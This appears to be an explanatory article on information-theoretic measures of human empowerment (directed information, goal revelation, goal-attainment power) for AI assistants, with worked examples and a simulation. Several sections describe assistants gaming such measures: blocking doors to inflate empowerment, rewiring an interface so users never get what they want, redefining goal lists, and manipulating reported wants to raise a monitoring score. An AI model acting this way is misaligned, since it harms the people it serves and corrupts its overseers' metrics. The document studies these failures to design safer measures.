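G is the person's goal, A is her sequence of actions, and ξ is the course of events over a fixed number of steps. E is closed-loop empowerment, where she can respond to what happens. I(A → ξ) is the directed information from her actions to events under her actual behaviour, I(G; ξ) is goal revelation, and B is a minimum computed from her goal-attainment power. The observer initially considers her N candidate goals equally likely, and the assistant can't see which one she has.

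The last inequality holds because empowerment is the largest directed information that any behaviour could produce, and her actual behaviour is one of the possibilities.

Directed information, the one-way measure behind closed-loop empowerment, counts a person's effect on events but not the events' effect on her. If a radio plays songs at random and she nods at the ones she likes, her nods and the songs have some mutual information. But the directed information from nods to songs is zero, because nodding doesn't change what the radio plays.

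The middle inequality holds because her goal can affect events only through what she does, so events can't carry more information about her goal than her actions put into them. If she acts without seeing what happens, this follows from the standard rule that processing a signal can't add information to it. When she reacts to events, that rule no longer applies directly. For example, if you know that she nodded, you can learn something about her taste by finding out which song was playing, although she had no influence over the song. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues therefore use a result James Massey proved in 1990 for channels with feedback.

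This step also assumes that the assistant responds only to what the model counts as the person's actions. Harms's imaginary servants, who read the queen's favourite dish from her face, would break the inequality, because the meals would reveal her goal completely even though the directed information from her orders would be zero.

For the first inequality, imagine an observer who guesses the goal from the result. If the window ends up open, he guesses that she wanted it open. If she usually gets what she wants, he is usually right, and Fano's inequality limits how uncertain someone can be who is usually right. The minimum is

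B = log₂ N − h(c) − (1 − c) log₂(N − 1),

where h(c) = −c log₂ c − (1 − c) log₂(1 − c), and c is 2 to the power of her goal-attainment power, divided by N. If c is below 1/N, B is zero. With ζ = 1 and no discount, c is her average chance of success across the candidate goals. With four goals, B is 2 bits if she always succeeds, 1.37 bits if she succeeds 90% of the time, 0.21 bits at 50%, and zero at 25%, which is no better than a random guess. A higher ζ makes the minimum more cautious. With ζ = 2 and a 90% chance of reaching each goal, B is only about 1 bit.

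Suppose a woman has a panel with eight buttons. Four do things she might want, such as opening the window or calling a nurse. The other four change the colour of her lamp, which she never wants. She presses one button. The buttons always work, but one time in ten she hits one of the other three useful buttons by mistake.

| Quantity | What it measures | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum from goal-attainment power | How reachable her goals are | 1.37 |
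| Goal revelation | How well the result identifies her goal | 1.37 |
| Directed information | The influence her behaviour exerts | 2 |
| Empowerment | The influence she could exert | 3 |

The top two values are equal because she makes each possible mistake equally often. In general, goal revelation can be higher than the minimum.

### Influence that her goal doesn't explain

In this example, directed information exceeds goal revelation by 0.63 bits, which is her goal-blind influence. It comes from her slips, since pressing the wrong button affects the room just as much as pressing the right one. The general formula is

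I(A → ξ) = I(G; ξ) + I(A → ξ | G),

where the last term is the influence her actions still have once you know her goal. It is zero for anyone who pursues each goal without randomness.

Her empowerment is 1 bit higher than the directed information here. She doesn't use that extra capacity, and she doesn't need it, because 2 bits are enough to specify one of four goals.

Effective empowerment is 1 bit both for the woman who flips a coin between tea and coffee and for a nursing home resident whose preference the assistant doesn't know. In the formula, the coin flipper's bit is goal-blind influence, while the resident's is goal revelation.

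Goal revelation also isn't lower for someone who knows what she wants. Because the observer's starting assumption about her goal is fixed, a kitchen that brings whatever she orders gives her 1 bit even if she always wants tea. But to calculate this, someone has to decide that coffee is a candidate goal and predict what she would do if she wanted it.

### The toggle board

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that empowerment can exceed goal revelation by any amount. Their example amounts to a hall with four doors and a board of seven toggle switches. Each door leads to a different room, and the person's goal is to enter one of them, where she then stays. The toggles do nothing except change position. At each of three steps, she can try a door, flip a toggle or wait. The assistant can either free the toggles and block the doors, or open the doors and freeze the toggles.

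If the toggles are free, she has eight options at each step, because she can flip any one of the seven or leave them all alone. Over three steps, that gives 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible courses of events, or 9 bits. If the doors are open, she can enter any of four rooms at any of three steps or stay in the hall throughout, which gives 13 possible courses of events, or 3.70 bits.

| What the assistant does | Empowerment | Goal revelation | Chance that she reaches the room she wants |
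|---|---|---|---|
| Frees the toggles and blocks the doors | 9 bits | 0 bits | 0% |
| Opens the doors and freezes the toggles | 3.70 bits | 2 bits | 100% |

An assistant that maximises her empowerment therefore shuts her out of every room she might want to enter. Goal revelation is then zero, because she keeps trying a door that won't open, and nothing changes whichever door she tries. She could use the toggles to signal which room she wants, but that would reveal at most 2 bits and wouldn't get her into the room.

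With m toggles, N doors and T steps, the empowerment score is T log₂(m + 1) for the toggles and log₂(NT + 1) for the doors. The toggles' score is proportional to the number of steps, while the doors' score grows only logarithmically. Over ten steps, seven toggles give 30 bits and four doors give 5.36. The toggles score higher over any number of steps if there are more of them than doors, and even one toggle scores higher over enough steps. For example, if the assistant looks five steps ahead, one toggle gives 5 bits and four doors give 4.39.

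This example has the same structure as the one about the hospital patient's operation and lamp, and also depends on the assistant having to choose. But the proof covers any number of goals, so the problem isn't limited to one set of numbers.

Effective empowerment gives the right answer here as long as she keeps trying the door she wants. Her actual behaviour then has 2 bits of influence if the assistant opens the doors and none if it blocks them. But if she gave up on the doors and flipped toggles at random, she could have up to 9 bits of goal-blind effective empowerment.

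### The rewired interface

Goal revelation would steer an assistant away from the toggle board, but it has a serious fault. Suppose a woman wants either tea or coffee, and a kitchen brings what she orders 90% of the time and nothing otherwise. Her order becomes clear whenever a drink arrives, so goal revelation is 0.9 bits. Now suppose someone rewires the ordering system so that tea orders produce coffee and vice versa.

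| Kitchen | Goal revelation | Chance that she gets what she wants | Minimum from goal-attainment power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 0.9 bits | 90% | 0.53 bits |
| Rewired | 0.9 bits | 0% | 0 bits |

An observer who knows about the rewiring can still tell from the drink that arrives what she wanted. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that goal revelation stays the same under any such rearrangement of outcomes among goals. With four goals there are 24 ways to assign the outcomes, and in nine of them no goal leads to the right outcome. Reddy and colleagues' shuffled keyboard is a one-step case of the same problem.

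An assistant that maximised goal revelation could even have a reason to do the rewiring, because a kitchen that always brings the wrong drink scores a full bit on that measure, more than one that brings the right drink 90% of the time.

The proof assumes that she keeps ordering the same way. If she noticed the swap, she could order coffee whenever she wanted tea and again get tea 90% of the time. So the result matters most where people can't easily find out how an interface works, or where the assistant changes it faster than they can learn it.

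Programs that teach themselves skills use the same kind of score without this difficulty. A robot picks a number, acts according to it, and gets a reward if an observer can tell which number it picked. Swapping skills 3 and 5 doesn't lower the robot's reward, because the numbers have no meaning apart from the skills. A person's goals do have meaning, so someone who wants tea is worse off if they get coffee.

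Reddy and colleagues had tried to detect bad interfaces by assuming that confused users give noisier commands. Goal-attainment power doesn't need that assumption, because it measures whether the user gets what she was trying to get. By contrast, no measure that stays the same when outcomes are swapped can guarantee anyone a minimum chance of success.

### Fifty thousand random states

The toggle board and the rewired interface are deliberately extreme. To compare the measures in more ordinary conditions, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 environments with 50 states each. In every state, the simulated person had eight actions and five possible outcomes, any of which could be her goal. They drew each action's outcome probabilities at random. The person always took the action most likely to achieve her goal, and each round lasted a single step.

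The inequalities held in all 50,000 states. On average, empowerment was 0.585 bits, goal revelation 0.497 bits and the minimum 0.274 bits. Goal-attainment power averaged 1.23 bits with ζ = 1, which corresponds to a success rate of about 47%.

With five equally likely goals, an observer starts with 2.32 bits of uncertainty, so the outcome removed only about a fifth of it. Most of the rest, 1.69 bits, remained because different actions could lead to the same outcome. The other 0.14 bits remained because, in a third of the states, the same action was best for two goals. This second cause limits goal revelation however reliably actions lead to outcomes. If a hundred goals lead to only two kinds of behaviour, events can't reveal more than one bit about which goal she has.

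The simulation also tested whether the measures rank states in the same order. Ranking states by the minimum or by goal-attainment power gives the same order here, because the two rise and fall together.

| Measures compared | Pairs of states in the same order | Same best state out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment and goal revelation | About 88% | 57.8% |
| Goal revelation and the minimum | About 81% | 41.8% |
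| Empowerment and the minimum | About 79% | Not reported |

Two unrelated rankings would share a best state only 2% of the time, so the agreement is considerable. Even when the best states differed, they were usually close. On average, the state with the highest minimum had higher goal revelation than about 96% of the states in its environment. Agreement fell as the number of actions and outcomes grew, and rose when individual actions were more predictable.

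As Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out, these conditions favour agreement between the measures. Every outcome is a goal, so the person can't have influence she doesn't need for any of her goals, and no outcomes have changed places. The measures still often pick different states, even though the simulation leaves out both faults that the proofs describe. The simulation also ranks states that a program drew at random. An assistant that could create new states would have a reason to look for states with many more toggles than doors, which the simulation leaves out.

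### What if the toggles count?

Goal-attainment power gives the right answer in the hall because the four rooms are the only candidate goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues don't calculate what would happen if the toggle positions were candidate goals too, so the following figures are not from their paper.

In three steps, the person can flip none, one, two or three of the seven toggles, which gives 1 + 7 + 21 + 35 = 64 possible patterns. If the doors are open instead, she can end up in one of the four rooms or still in the hall, for five end states. Suppose every end state is a candidate goal, she makes no mistakes, and there is no discount. Her goal-attainment power is then log₂ 64 = 6 bits with the toggles and log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits with the doors. An assistant that maximises this measure would now also block the doors.

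Her mistakes don't change the result much. If she gets each step right only 90% of the time and ζ is 2, the toggles still give her at least 5.1 bits, while the doors give her at most 2.32.

The toggles can outscore the doors with far fewer than 64 patterns. If the candidate goals are the four rooms and any five reachable patterns other than the starting one, the toggles score log₂ 5 and the doors score log₂ 4. Goals she can't reach add nothing to the sum, so the higher score doesn't show that every door is shut.

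The 2026 axioms don't determine which patterns should count. Heitzig and Potham required every state to belong to at least one goal, and their derivation of the formula depends on this requirement. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues drop it because they don't want a goal that is already satisfied before anyone acts. Power therefore has no lower limit in their version, and it is minus infinity when the assistant blocks all four doors and only the rooms count.

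Restoring the requirement would help only if the list were coarse. If being in the hall counted as a single goal, whatever the toggles show, blocking the doors would give her 0 bits and opening them 2.32, so the assistant would open them. But a list with a separate goal for every toggle pattern also covers every state, and it leads the assistant to block the doors. The axiom requires a complete list but doesn't specify how finely the list should divide the world.

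The choice of list matters even more if the assistant can influence it. Suppose a patient already controls the colour of her lamp, and "the lamp is on" is the only goal on her list. If the assistant replaces it with eight goals, one for each colour, her score rises from 0 to 3 bits although nothing in her room has changed. Heitzig and Potham warn that faults in training could produce "convenient" goal sets and "wishful thinking". Ruiz-Serra and colleagues write that an assistant maximising goal-attainment power can game the choice of goals. They announce a companion manuscript on the problem and an architectural change that would address it, but their November paper doesn't describe the change.

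### A minimum estimated from records

The minimum B is hard to check in a system that people already use, because it depends on how well they would do with goals they don't have. The first inequality can also fail if one course of events can satisfy two goals. For the woman whose assistant satisfies ten compatible goals whatever she does, B would be 3.3 bits, although goal revelation is zero. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues avoid this problem in the theorem by counting only the first goal that events satisfy, so someone who reaches her goal after satisfying another counts as having failed.

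They also prove a second minimum that allows goals to overlap and that one can estimate from records of use. It needs two numbers. P is the share of sessions in which the person gets what she was trying to get, and K is the average number of candidate goals that a session satisfies, whether she wanted them or not. K/N is then the chance that a session satisfies a goal picked at random. Goal revelation is at least

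P log₂ [P / (K/N)] + (1 − P) log₂ [(1 − P) / (1 − K/N)].

This measures how much the success rate differs from chance. The table shows some results for ten candidate goals.

| Sessions in which she gets what she wants | Goals satisfied per session | Minimum goal revelation |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2 | 1.2 bits |
| 80% | 5 | 0.28 bits |
| 50% | 2 | 0.32 bits |
| 20% | 2 | 0 bits |
| 0% | 2 | 0.32 bits |

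If a session satisfies five of the ten goals, an 80% success rate is weaker evidence that the system responds to her, since she would succeed half the time by luck. The bottom row has the same fault as the rewired kitchen. Never getting what she wants gives the same value as getting it half the time, because both success rates are informative about her goal. Anyone using the formula therefore has to check that P is higher than K/N.

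Ruiz-Serra and colleagues suggest using this minimum to monitor how much power people keep as AI systems take over more tasks. They worry about gradual disempowerment, in which people lose control through many small transfers that each seem unremarkable. The two averages don't need much data. With 1,000 independent sessions, an estimated success rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points. But someone has to find out what each person wanted in each session and determine which goals the session satisfied. The researchers don't test the method on a real system in the paper.

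The formula also assumes that all goals are equally common, but real users' goals are not. Suppose 95% of listeners want the same one of ten songs, and a music service plays that song to everyone. Entering the raw success rate of 95% gives a minimum of about 2.9 bits, although the service ignores what people ask for. Calculating the success rate for each goal separately and then averaging them avoids this error. The average is 10%, the same as chance, and the formula then gives a minimum of zero bits.

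Ruiz-Serra and colleagues advise against using the minimum as a training signal, because rewarding a system for its score on a measure corrupts the measure. A system trained to raise the minimum might, for example, influence what people report having wanted. It could also raise the minimum by working against them. With ten candidate goals, a system that satisfies five in every session but never the one the person is pursuing scores 1 bit. A system that satisfies five and includes the person's goal 80% of the time scores only 0.28 bits.
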